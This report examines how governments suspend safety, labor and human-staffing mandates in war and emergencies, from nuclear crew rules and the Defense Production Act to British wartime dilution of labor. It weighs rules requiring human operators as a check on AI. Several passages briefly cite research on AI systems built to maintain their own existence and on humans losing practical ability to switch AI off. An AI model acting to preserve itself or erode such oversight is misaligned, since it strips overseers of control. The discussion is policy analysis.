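# Wartime and Emergency Suspension of Safety and Labor Mandates

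## Suspended rules and the question of human operators

Industrial countries regulate work that can injure people or damage its surroundings. Their laws set who may run a reactor, how many hours a driver may spend at the wheel, how much radiation a repair worker may absorb and what a power station may emit from its chimney. Governments at war or in an emergency have often temporarily suspended such rules. In 1915, Britain opened skilled engineering work to less skilled people so that its factories could produce more shells. In 2020, the United States let truck drivers carrying emergency supplies exceed their normal hours. The effects on output, workers and the rules themselves varied considerably from case to case.

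AI systems are doing more of the work of running essential infrastructure, and some researchers want the law to keep people in charge of it. A government could suspend such a law in a crisis, as governments have suspended other safety rules. How relevant those earlier cases are depends on the kind of rule and the kind of crisis.

### What mandates constrain

A mandate is a binding rule on staffing, working hours, safety or emissions. A suspension temporarily lifts all or part of a mandate. Mandates constrain different things, so a government's gain from suspending one depends on what it constrains.

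| What the rule governs | A typical mandate | What a suspension buys |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do a job | Only licensed or apprenticed people may do it | A larger pool of workers |
| How long people may work | Maximum hours, minimum rest | More hours from the same people |
| What exposure they may bear | A cap on radiation dose, dust or fumes | Entry to places and tasks otherwise closed |
| How people handle dangerous material | A limit on the explosives in one building or ship | Faster production and loading |
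| What a plant may emit | A ceiling on smoke, gases or hot water | More output from existing plant |
| How many people must be on duty | A minimum crew, the smallest number of qualified people allowed on duty at one time | Operation with fewer people, or with none |

A suspension is temporary, unlike a repeal, though the two can look alike to workers. American radiation rules, for instance, have long included a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", in addition to numerical caps. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that on July 1, 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, proposed to remove references to that standard from its regulations and guidance. This would be a lasting change made through ordinary rulemaking, unlike a dose limit that a government raises only for the length of an accident.

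### Limits on people and requirements for people

Most of the rules in the table limit how long employees may work, how close they may get to the hazard, and what training they must have. Emission ceilings and most explosives rules restrict the plant more than the worker, but suspending them has a similar effect because existing plants can produce more. A minimum-crew rule is different because it is a human-operation rule, which requires a person to be present at, or in control of, a given post. Suspending it allows work to continue without that person.

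Control room operators at American nuclear power stations are covered by the *Work hours* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of July 2026, it allows them to work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts, and a 34-hour break in every nine-day period. Those on 12-hour shifts must also average between two and three days off a week, depending on their duties, unless the plant instead holds everyone to a weekly average of 54 hours. The stated objective is to prevent impairment from fatigue. These limits may change, because the NRC (2026) proposed in June to replace prescriptive requirements in its fitness-for-duty regulations, which include the limits, with a performance-based framework.

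The same operators count toward a minimum crew. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, the NRC reviewed how plants staffed their control rooms. Dircks (1982), in *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed to the commissioners a rule requiring someone with a senior operator's license to be in the control room whenever the unit was running, while the senior operator in charge stayed free to move about the site. The staffing rule that the NRC published on July 11, 1983 set the minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators for every shift, so that a plant could handle emergencies as well as routine operation. The NRC's *Task HF1*, a work item on shift staffing, listed separately the numbers and functions of staff, their minimum qualifications, and limits on overtime, shift length and rotation.

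Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant does not have to meet the limits on working hours during an emergency declared under its own emergency plan, and it does not need to apply for permission to exceed them. The crew rule still applies, because it expressly covers emergencies. A large part of its purpose is to have qualified people at the plant when one begins.

The rules also conflict, because limiting working hours raises the number of operators needed for each post. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At an average of 54 hours a person, that requires 3.1 people per post, before any allowance for leave, training or sickness. At 72 hours, it requires 2.3. A station that has lost a quarter of its operators to illness could therefore still fill every post for a while if the regulator let the rest work 72 hours week after week. In March 2020, early in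 the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC offered similar relief: it was ready to exempt individual plants from the hours limits, on request, if they used other controls on fatigue. The offer relaxed a safety rule, but it also made it easier to keep licensed people at the controls.

Rules about who may do a job are hard to assign to either group. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a reactor operator as an individual licensed to manipulate a control of the facility. A newer part of the Code, for commercial nuclear plants, forbids the plant's owner, with a stated exception, to let "anyone" without the appropriate license do so. That is an ordinary limit when applied to an untrained employee, but it might work as a human-operation rule when applied to an automatic controller, although lawyers could dispute whether "anyone" includes software.

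Regulators can also loosen human-operation rules without an emergency. In its guidance on exemptions from the 1983 crew rule, the NRC expects automation and new reactor designs to change the roles, makeup and size of crews. For reactors designed to get through an accident without operator help, the newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a staffing plan that explains how licensed staff will continually monitor the reactors and remain responsible for them at all times. This still requires people, but it is less strict than requiring a set number of them in a particular room.

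Other fields have such rules too. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* gives air traffic control as an example and proposes minimum staffing laws for schools and care work, mainly for the sake of jobs and good service. Some American states require a person to take part in certain decisions rather than to staff a post. A Washington State law, described in Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

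As machines improve, it matters more whether a rule requires a person to be present or to be in control. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a phase in which AI directs human manual labor, probably before fully autonomous robot factories exist. Cotra and Lee disagree about almost every date in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, but Lee, the more skeptical, accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. A control room staffed by people following an AI's instructions would satisfy a rule that only set a minimum number of staff. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and security risk in critical infrastructure, concludes that operators must design, exercise and maintain human control, and cannot assume they have it because they are nominally able to override the machine.

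### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a facility or post that much else depends on, such as a grid control room, a port or a reactor. If a regional grid control room stops working, hospitals, water pumps and data centers may all be disrupted within hours, whereas customers of a closed bakery can go to another one.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between an AI system and people who supply something it needs. If the AI can get the same thing from any of several identical groups, they bid each other down until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. By that reasoning, the crew of one port among five interchangeable ports has little leverage, while the crew of the only port has a great deal. That leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, who may or may not use it for everyone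 else's benefit.

The proposal to require human operators at chokepoints relies on this kind of dependence. If AI systems need people to keep the power on or the cargo moving, people can still refuse, and a law could preserve that ability to refuse even after machines could do the work alone. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, suggested that humanity might deliberately delay AI's ability to sustain itself to keep such leverage, but warned that this could entrench conflict with systems built to maintain their own existence. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) more modestly recommends that people keep authority over high-consequence decisions in infrastructure, and that more autonomous systems remain open to monitoring, interruption and timely handover.

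Laws that require human operators are hardest to maintain in a crisis, when they sacrifice the most. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that rules mandating human oversight will often sacrifice something of value, and that the incentive to get around them grows with the sacrifice. They expected such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. Keeping a crew that a machine could replace costs only wages in an ordinary year, but in a war or a blackout it might also mean losing output or time that a government badly wants. Emergency powers may give that government a lawful way to operate without the crew.

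### Four kinds of scarcity

Emergencies differ in what they leave a country short of, and the shortage does much to decide which rule comes under strain.

Wars have typically caused shortages of shells, ships, fuel and electricity. Governments then come under pressure to suspend limits on hours, exposure, handling and emissions, because each limit keeps a factory or power station from producing as much as it physically could. Minimum-crew rules are less likely to be suspended. Workers are part of the productive capacity, so a government gains little by sending them away unless their presence slows the work or they are needed more elsewhere.

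When an army recruits workers or a disease keeps them at home, employers can find it hard to comply with hours limits, license requirements and minimum crew sizes all at once. An employer can work its remaining staff longer, take on people it would normally turn away, or operate with a smaller crew. Operating with a smaller crew has usually been the most dangerous option where the crew was there for safety. An AI system able to do the missing workers' jobs would change that risk. A worker shortage is therefore an especially awkward emergency for a rule requiring human operators, because the rule would forbid the obvious remedy.

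In an accident, operators may have only minutes to act and cannot wait for a regulator to approve a departure from the rules. Limits that lapse automatically have the practical advantage of avoiding this delay. The need for speed can also be a reason to automate a task instead of leaving it to human operators. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* treats full automation, within preset safety constraints and with a fallback, as suited to the instantaneous physical stabilization of infrastructure. Requiring a person to act before a device could isolate a fault on the grid would do harm. A sensible human-operation rule must therefore specify which jobs it covers, and the case for it is stronger where decisions take minutes or hours.

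A crisis can also leave staff without machines they can trust. After a cyberattack or a bad software update, they may not know whether the readings on their screens are true or whether a command will work as labeled. They then need manual fallback, which means running equipment by hand when its automatic or networked controls fail or cannot be trusted. In such an emergency, a government has reason to add people to a post, but those people must still know how to do the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to intervene in an AI system but find it increasingly difficult to do so because it lacks a workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures all make switching off the system less disruptive.

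A single emergency can cause several of these shortages, and they may require conflicting responses. A country at war may have reason to automate power generation because it needs more electricity and has fewer operators, but reason not to because an enemy is inside its control software.

### Reasoning from past cases

A past suspension is good evidence that governments can suspend such rules. Records often show who asked for the suspension, what legal instrument the government used, what safeguard replaced the rule, and whether the rule came back. Where output and injury figures survive, readers can sometimes judge whether the suspension achieved its purpose and whom it harmed.

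It is much harder to establish how often rules are suspended in a crisis. Suspensions are recorded in dated orders and sometimes in public inquiries, but officials seldom record that a rule stayed in force, for example that a night shift was fully staffed. Any collection of famous suspensions therefore probably overstates how readily rules are suspended, and it is hard to tell by how much.

Wartime precedents are also harder to apply to a rule that requires human operators instead of AI. Through most of the past century, no machine could have replaced the crew of a ship's bridge or a reactor control room. Governments kept people at those posts during wars because they had no alternative, so these cases are weak evidence about what a government would do if it had a capable substitute. Cases in which a substitute did exist deserve more weight, even when they are small or obscure.

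The rule's purpose would also be new. The 1983 crew rule followed an accident that the whole country had watched, while a rule against dependence on AI would guard against a danger that might seem remote while the grid was failing. But operators would have an immediate stake in defending the rule. Just Tech notes that unions already regard laws that keep a human in the loop as vital protection against job loss. Organized operators can make a waiver politically damaging.

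History is a more reliable guide to drafting rules. The reactor work-hour limits were written in advance to lapse during a declared plant emergency. A human-operation rule could likewise specify in advance which shortages justify a waiver, who may grant it, what substitute safeguard the operator must provide, and when the waiver ends.

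## How governments lift rules in an emergency

Governments have five main legal ways to lift a mandate in an emergency. In a statutory suspension, the legislature either sets the rule aside itself or gives the head of government the power to do so. A waiver lets a named party or class depart from a rule, usually on conditions and until a fixed date. With enforcement discretion, a regulator announces that it will temporarily not penalize certain breaches, although the rule stays in force. An override order requires someone to do something that another rule or an approved plan would prevent. Finally, a rule may contain its own emergency clause, such as the one that exempts American reactor operators from their working-hours limits during a declared plant emergency.

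| Instrument | Who decides | On what finding | Typical conditions | How long | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory suspension | The legislature, or an executive it has empowered | War or national emergency | Whatever the statute attaches, such as overtime pay | Often the war plus some months | Anyone with standing, if the executive exceeds its power |
| Waiver | The regulator, usually on application | The applicant needs relief and can stay safe enough | Compensating controls (substitute safeguards), reporting | To a fixed date | Workers or neighbors, where the law gives them a hearing |
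| Enforcement discretion | The regulator | Compliance is impractical for now | Keeping records, limiting harm | Until the regulator withdraws it | Few people, though some statutes let citizens sue the violator |
| Override order | A president or minister | Defense or supply requires the action | The terms of the order | Until it expires or the government revokes it | The recipient, or a government whose rule it displaces |
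| Built-in emergency clause | Often the operator on the spot, sometimes the government | An event that the rule defines | Limits written into the clause | While the event lasts | The regulator or a court, usually afterward |

Enforcement discretion gives a company the least legal protection. In March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting if the agency agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. Companies had to document each lapse, and the agency ended the policy on August 31. The policy did not change companies' legal duties, so a neighbor could still sue a polluter under any statute that allows citizen suits. Suing the agency for its leniency is harder because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review a regulator's decision not to enforce.

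### Emergency clauses on hours and safety

In March 1917, a month before the United States entered the First World War, Congress let the president suspend the eight-hour daily limit for laborers and mechanics on government contracts during a national emergency. The clause, part of a naval spending act, required employers to pay at least time and a half beyond the eighth hour. It set no new maximum on hours and included no safeguard against fatigue. In 1962, Congress replaced the eight-hour laws with a permanent system of overtime pay, making the condition of the wartime suspension the ordinary rule.

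The International Labour Organization's first convention, adopted in 1919, generally limited working hours in industry to eight a day and 48 a week. Article 14 allows a government to suspend the convention "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". It sets no time limit, requires no extra pay or rest, and lets the government judge whether the emergency is serious enough. Article 3 sets a stricter rule for smaller disruptions. An employer may exceed the limits after an accident, for urgent repairs to machinery or in case of force majeure, but only as far as necessary to avoid serious interference with the ordinary working of the business.

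Section 16 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is more demanding. It allows the Secretary of Labor to grant variations and exemptions from any part of the Act where they are necessary "to avoid serious impairment of the national defense", but the secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing. No such measure may last more than six months unless affected employees have been notified and offered a hearing. These steps let workers object, but they also make the clause poorly suited to an emergency that develops in hours.

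A human-operation rule could borrow from any of these texts. If it copied Article 14, the government of the day would decide whether the rule stayed in force. The American safety clause would at least require the government to justify a suspension to the affected operators.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 in the third month of the Korean War. Four of its seven original titles, which covered property requisitioning, wage and price controls, labor disputes and credit, had lapsed by July 1953, leaving Titles I, III and VII.

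Title I lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts it is capable of carrying out, and to perform them ahead of its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause hardship. A subsection added in 1975 covers energy supplies specifically. Anyone who willfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

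The Defense Production Act's priority power, which the government uses routinely, lets it get the same product as other customers, but sooner. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, compares this to jumping a queue. The allocation power is much broader. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, but presidents have barely used it since, so courts have had few chances to decide its limits.

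Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production, usually after the president determines that certain conditions exist. This money can help build a factory for electrical transformers without changing the safety rules that apply inside it.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act includes definitions, powers to gather information and the Act's expiry date. It also lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Here Congress did expressly write relief from a federal law into the Act. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official said in June 2026 that he wanted to use these agreements to let suppliers work together on shortages and "essentially collude".

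Section 707, also in Title VII, shields people and companies from liability for "damages or penalties" for any act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Its clearest use is against a claim from a customer whose delivery is late because the government's order went first. Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Risks Related to the Defense Production Act* (2020) warned that a contractor who settles such a claim has no automatic right to repayment from the government, and raised liability for injuries as a separate question. The section of the U.S. Code that contains this protection also forbids suppliers to charge more for priority orders than for comparable ones.

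Presidents can use the priority powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) without an emergency if they judge an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the Act's findings, national defense includes preparing for natural disasters. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would limit these powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

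### Which rules the Act displaces

The Defense Production Act contains no general power to suspend safety and labor law, though people sometimes think it does. Its effect on other rules depends on whether they are labor, federal safety or state rules.

The Defense Production Act gives a president the least power over labor law. Title I's priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so a president cannot use it to make people take a job or stay in one. The title on labor disputes expired in 1953, and wage controls would need a joint resolution of Congress. An employer with a priority order may want its staff to work longer, but it must still follow the ordinary law on overtime and rest.

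The Act also does not authorize a president to set aside federal safety statutes. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act twenty years later and gave it a separate defense exemption that provides for hearings. Congress would have had little reason to do this if an order under the older Act already had the same effect. Section 707 of the older Act creates some uncertainty because it is not limited to penalties under state law, so a company might invoke it against a federal fine for something that an order under that Act required. The section does not mention orders to stop work or correct a hazard.

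State law is the most exposed, as a dispute over a California oil pipeline has shown. The pipeline spilled about 142,000 gallons of oil in 2015, and a 2020 consent decree (a court-approved settlement) gave the State Fire Marshal sole authority to decide when it was safe to restart. In October 2025, the marshal refused to allow a restart. The state wanted repairs wherever corrosion had reached 30 percent, while the owner, Sable Offshore, said it had repaired everything at 40 percent or more (Welsh 2026, *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore*). Sable then asked the Secretary of Energy to order the company to operate the pipeline.

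*Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that an order under the Act has the force of federal law and so prevails over conflicting state law. The Act covers the allocation of services, which it defines to include any effort needed to produce an industrial resource. In the office's view, a president can therefore compel production as well as divide up existing stocks. By this reasoning, an order requiring oil to flow immediately would override a state permit rule that made that impossible. The order could also name the state laws it displaced.

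The opinion treats regulation much like liability for accidents. It notes that state licensing and negligence suits both guard against substandard professional work, and argues that the Act can displace either on grounds of necessity. It also says that a president's finding of necessity is probably immune from review under the main statute for challenging agencies. In the opinion, the executive branch was advising on its own powers, and it accepted Sable's account of the facts without checking it.

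On March 13, 2026, ten days after the opinion, the Energy Department ordered Sable to resume pumping and transporting oil, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026). California challenged the order in court. In August, a federal judge ruled that the order took precedence over the consent decree and rejected the state's argument that the government had not shown enough facts to justify it. He transferred enforcement of the decree to the federal pipeline safety agency. Welsh reports that he also fined Sable $1.5 million for violating the decree.

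The pipeline therefore still had a safety regulator, but not the official who had refused to let it restart. The federal government had also used a waiver, a special permit for Sable that California challenged in a separate suit in July (Gillies 2026, *Attorney General Challenges Legality of Trump Administration's Special Permit for Sable Offshore*). Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* expected the August ruling to encourage similar federal orders, but not to settle whether they are legal. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act*, likewise thought the opinion could apply far beyond one oil company.

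This matters for rules requiring human operators because a state could pass one. Suppose a state required five licensed operators on each shift at a power station, and the federal government ordered the station to generate power immediately. If the owner had five operators available, it could obey both governments, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion the state rule would not necessarily be overridden. If only three were available, the state rule would conflict with the order and probably be overridden. An order that expressly displaced the rule might override it in either case. A federal statute would protect the rule considerably more because, according to the opinion, the rights such orders create are still subject to federal constraints. The protection would still be incomplete because the same office concluded that an order may displace sanctions under a consent decree even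 when the decree rests on federal claims.

### AI companies and power supply

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials gave the company until that Friday to accept the government's terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a national security supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

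The legal argument depended on whether the government was asking for an existing product. Rozenshtein distinguished two possible demands. The Pentagon might have wanted the same model without the contract terms that restricted its use. It could have called that the same product on new conditions, while Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of the service it sold. Or the Pentagon might have demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions, which looks much more like ordering a new product. The Act's regulations normally let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government on the contract terms, and that forced retraining would be harder to defend.

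The limits that Anthropic was defending were its own contract terms and training choices, not statutory requirements, and Title I was written to rearrange contracts. If an AI vendor's terms of sale required a human operator at a power station, that requirement would be vulnerable to Title I in the same way.

President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report on their training and safety tests, in an order since rescinded. In September 2026, President Trump said that existing laws, including this one, already gave the government power to rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested such laws against the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

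For power supply, the government has mostly used the Act to spend money. Bloomberg's *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* (2026) reported that Trump signed five determinations on April 20, 2026, covering coal power, natural gas, petroleum and the electricity grid. The Fiscal Times' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Fund Energy Projects* (2026) listed coal plants, transformer factories and grid equipment among the possible projects, and reported that the Energy Department could also bypass regulatory hold-ups. That description could mislead, because Title III lets a president skip only some of the title's own procedures, such as notifying Congress before making large loans. Its wording for this is similar to the coal determination's finding that action was needed to avert a shortfall that "would severely impair national defense capability", and it does not relax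 the safety or emission rules at a power station.

In September, Trump allowed the Interior and Energy departments to use certain energy powers under the Defense Production Act independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). By October, funds under the Act were going to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Orders that keep aging power plants running are issued under a different statute, the Federal Power Act.

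### When the emergency ends

A sunset is a fixed date or event at which a suspension ends unless someone renews it. "The end of the war" is hard to apply as a sunset. The fighting in the First World War stopped on November 11, 1918, but the peace treaties took years to negotiate and ratify. Many British laws and contracts were to last for "the present war" or used similar words, so an employer and a ministry could reasonably have disagreed about whether a wartime power still existed.

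Ten days after the armistice, the UK Parliament passed the *Termination of the Present War (Definition) Act, 1918*. It let the King in Council, in effect the government, declare a single date on which the war would legally count as having ended. The date had to be as near as possible to the exchange or deposit of ratifications of the peace treaties, but the declaration was conclusive even if disputed. The government could end particular departmental powers earlier and set separate dates for peace with individual enemy countries.

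The Act replaced many possible disputes with one official date, and it left the choice of that date largely to the government whose powers would expire. The general date was August 31, 1921, almost three years after the armistice.

New Zealand treated the war as having ended on January 10, 1920, the day the Treaty of Versailles took effect. Its government then published a list of what would happen to each wartime law, under the heading *Effect on War Legislation of the Termination of the War* in the *New Zealand Gazette*. The power to keep police officers on past retirement age ended after three months. Schools could appoint temporary teachers for another six months, but none of them could stay more than twelve months after the war. A power over teachers from enemy countries was to last for "a reasonable time", with no end date given.

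A 1914 amendment to the mining law included a safety rule on winding ropes, which raise and lower the cages in a shaft. A wartime provision of 1917 also postponed this rule until six months after the war, so it took effect in July 1920. Parliament had ordered bars to stop selling alcohol at six o'clock during the war and for six months afterward, but in 1918 it repealed the expiry clause and made early closing permanent.

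A fixed expiry date avoids arguments about when an emergency is over, but the legislature has to keep deciding whether to renew the law. The Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that the date passed on September 30, 2025, and that Congress did not extend the act until November, to January 30, 2026. In December, Congress extended it again, to September 30, 2026, according to the report's February 2026 update. By mid-September, Phillips was reporting that the act would expire in December.

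Some of the Act would remain in force if the rest expired. Section 707's protection from liability has no expiration date, and a provision of the 1975 energy law preserves the president's power to allocate energy supplies unless Congress expressly ends that power.

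## Skill and staffing rules: British dilution of labor, 1915–1919

In 1915, Britain suspended the rules that reserved skilled engineering work for skilled men, and the government promised in writing to restore them after the war. Few of these rules were laws. Unions and employers had set them by agreement or custom, and union members enforced them by refusing to work for anyone who broke them. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (Rubin, 1989) lists among them apprenticeship rules, limits on overtime, closed shops (which employed only union members) and manning arrangements. Manning arrangements set which grade of worker had to run a machine, or how many machines one person could tend. They were an early counterpart to minimum-crew rules, but were meant to protect jobs and wages more than safety.

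### What dilution meant

Dilution means giving work reserved for skilled workers to less skilled ones, usually by splitting it into simpler tasks. The economist and labor historian G. D. H. Cole defined it similarly in 1915, according to the local history project Gathering Voices (2017), and added that simpler machinery often, but not always, came with it. The Ministry of Munitions made dilution a staffing policy in a circular that September. Factories were to employ women on all work they were suited to and keep skilled men for work that neither women nor less skilled men could do.

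Deskilling is a gradual fall in the skill an occupation demands, and it can happen over decades without anyone suspending a rule. Replacing workers with machines reduces the number of people needed for a given output, whereas dilution usually increased the factory's workforce, even when it brought in new machines. The historian Deborah Thom, in an essay published by Gale, also distinguishes dilution from substitution, in which women took over men's jobs directly. Foremen and newspapers often used "dilution" for both.

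A factory could divide a skilled job, such as a turner's, among several workers. A turner shapes metal on a lathe, which spins the piece against a cutting tool. In peacetime he might read the drawing, fix the metal in place, grind his own tools, choose the speed and depth of each cut, and measure the result as he went. A manager who needed thousands of identical shells could give each operation to a different person. One worker would cut the steel forging to length, another would turn the outside, a third would bore the cavity, and a fourth would cut the groove for the copper band that grips the gun's rifling. Each ran a semi-automatic lathe with the tools already in position and stops to halt them at the right depth. The operator clamped in the metal, pulled levers in a fixed order, and checked the finished piece with a gauge. A new worker could learn one such operation in weeks, while an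 apprentice turner typically served five years or more.

The factory still needed turners, but now to set up the machines and correct them as the tools wore down. If one turner could look after six lathes, twelve could keep 72 running instead of 12, provided the factory found 72 operators. In the spring of 1915, the unions and the engineering employers made the Shell and Fuses Agreement, which let semi-skilled men and women share craftsmen's work on shells. Fyfe (1918), in *Employers and Workmen Under the Munitions of War Acts*, notes that the agreement reserved the making of tools and gauges for skilled men and required those who set up the machines to be fully qualified.

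### From agreement to compulsion

Thomas Fyfe, a Glasgow judge who chaired the city's munitions tribunal, gives a close account in his book of how the rules came to be suspended. Engineering firms began losing men to the army as soon as the war started. Employers and union leaders held conferences from October 1914 to January 1915 without a definite result. The employers' federations offered to guarantee that any changes would last only for the war. The unions replied that this would bind only member firms, and asked for a government guarantee covering every employer.

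In February 1915, the government appointed a Committee on Production, which recommended opening skilled work to less skilled people under several safeguards. Employers were to record every departure from normal practice, and men who usually did a job were to keep their previous earnings. A government tribunal would settle disputes, and neither side could stop work.

Ministers and union leaders accepted most of this in the Treasury Agreement of March 1915. The miners' representatives walked out of the talks, apparently because they objected to compulsory arbitration. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, the main craft union, held out and won a supplementary agreement that provided for control of employers' profits and confined the relaxations to munitions work. But the Treasury Agreement was only a set of recommendations, and nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it.

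The shortage of artillery shells became a political crisis in May 1915, when the public learned that it had contributed to heavy losses on the Western Front. Heald's *For England's sake* recounts how the government created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George and began a huge recruitment drive for industrial workers. On July 2, Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act, which gave the recommendations legal force.

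The Act let the minister declare a munitions factory a "controlled establishment". The state then took most of any profit above a set level, and any custom that restricted production or employment was temporarily suspended unless it had the force of law. Trying to persuade a worker to follow such a custom became an offense. This was an unusual statutory suspension because Parliament was suspending rules it had not made.

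The Act also banned strikes and lockouts in munitions work. A striker could be fined £5 a day, and an employer £5 a day for each man locked out. In exchange, either side could take a dispute to arbitration. Fyfe counted more than 4,700 settlements in about three years. Most were about pay, but some were about what counted as a change of working practice under the Act. Local munitions tribunals dealt with offenses.

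The leaving certificate was the most resented part of the system. Employers had to see a certificate from the last employer before hiring anyone who had done munitions work in the previous six weeks, or risk a fine of up to £50. Managers became wary of hiring anyone without a certificate, so a worker who left without one could expect to be idle for six weeks. Fyfe, who was not a radical, called this a drastic interference with personal liberty, and the Minister of Munitions abolished the certificates by order in 1917. Later governments used broader forms of labor direction.

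### Resistance on the Clyde

Workers in the engineering shops and shipyards along the River Clyde, around Glasgow, put up the best-known resistance. In August 1915, shipwrights at the Fairfield yard struck over remarks that managers had written on the leaving certificates of two dismissed men. Fyfe's tribunal fined 17 of the strikers, and three went to prison for refusing to pay. After Parliament amended the Act in January 1916, courts could imprison people only for offenses such as forging a certificate.

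Lloyd George went to Glasgow on Christmas Day 1915 to argue for dilution, and a hall full of trade unionists shouted him down. The government then sent commissioners to negotiate dilution factory by factory. At the Parkhead forge, the shop stewards (the workers' elected representatives) accepted it on terms that included a say in how management carried it out. In March 1916, management stopped the chief steward, David Kirkwood, from visiting the women who had joined the works. A strike spread to neighboring factories. The government expelled Kirkwood and several other leaders from the city, and dilution continued.

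Many of these men had agreed to give up the rule and were fighting over who would supervise the change. Their national leaders had signed the Treasury Agreement, but this did not guarantee compliance in the workshops. The Spectator (1919) described continuing friction between union executives and local committees that tried to take over the executives' functions. UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915* records that strikes continued throughout the war despite the ban. Some 200,000 South Wales miners struck within two weeks after the Act passed, and the government granted most of their demands instead of trying to fine them all.

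Engineers also stopped the suspension from spreading beyond munitions. In May 1917, about 200,000 of them struck, partly because ministers planned to extend dilution to ordinary commercial work, which the government had earlier agreed to leave alone. Ministers dropped the plan.

### How many women came in

At Woolwich Arsenal, the state munitions works in London, the number of women rose from 125 at the outbreak of war to more than 18,000 by November 1916, according to Hansard (1916), the official record of parliamentary debates. In July 1916, a minister put the number of men released from the Arsenal at 5,000 (Hansard, 1916). One MP complained that the head of the pattern department refused dilution although he could not find any patternmakers.

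At one stage of the war, the munitions industries employed about two million people outside Admiralty work, a third of them women. In the metal trades as a whole, women's share of the workforce rose from roughly 9 percent in July 1914 to 25 percent in July 1918. In government establishments such as arsenals, it rose from about 3 percent to nearly half.

These figures measure women's employment, and dilution accounted for only part of it. Many women filled shells with explosive or worked presses in new factories, doing jobs no craftsman had ever held. The figures are also a poor guide to output per worker, because the same factories were changing their machines, products and working hours at the same time. Dilution clearly let a limited number of craftsmen support a much larger workforce, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect on shell output from the effects of these other changes.

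### The written promise

The Second Schedule of the 1915 Act set out the promise to the unions, which the owner of every controlled establishment undertook to follow. Departures from prewar practice were to last only for the war and were not to weaken the position of workers or their unions to resume the old customs afterward. A semi-skilled man doing a craftsman's job was to receive the usual district rate. As Hansard (1915) records, Lloyd George's amendment late in the bill's passage kept the arbitration system available for disputes about this undertaking for 12 months after the war, even if his ministry had closed by then.

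A union that wanted a custom restored would have to show what the custom had been, and employers did not always keep the evidence. In November 1917, an MP complained that Chatham dockyard had put two women on woodworking machines without posting the agreed form in the workshop. The Admiralty replied that it had told the men concerned and reported the change to a national committee on another form (Hansard, 1917). The Schedule also covered only controlled establishments, and by 1917 a joint committee of labor organizations was publishing advice on how to restore customs elsewhere.

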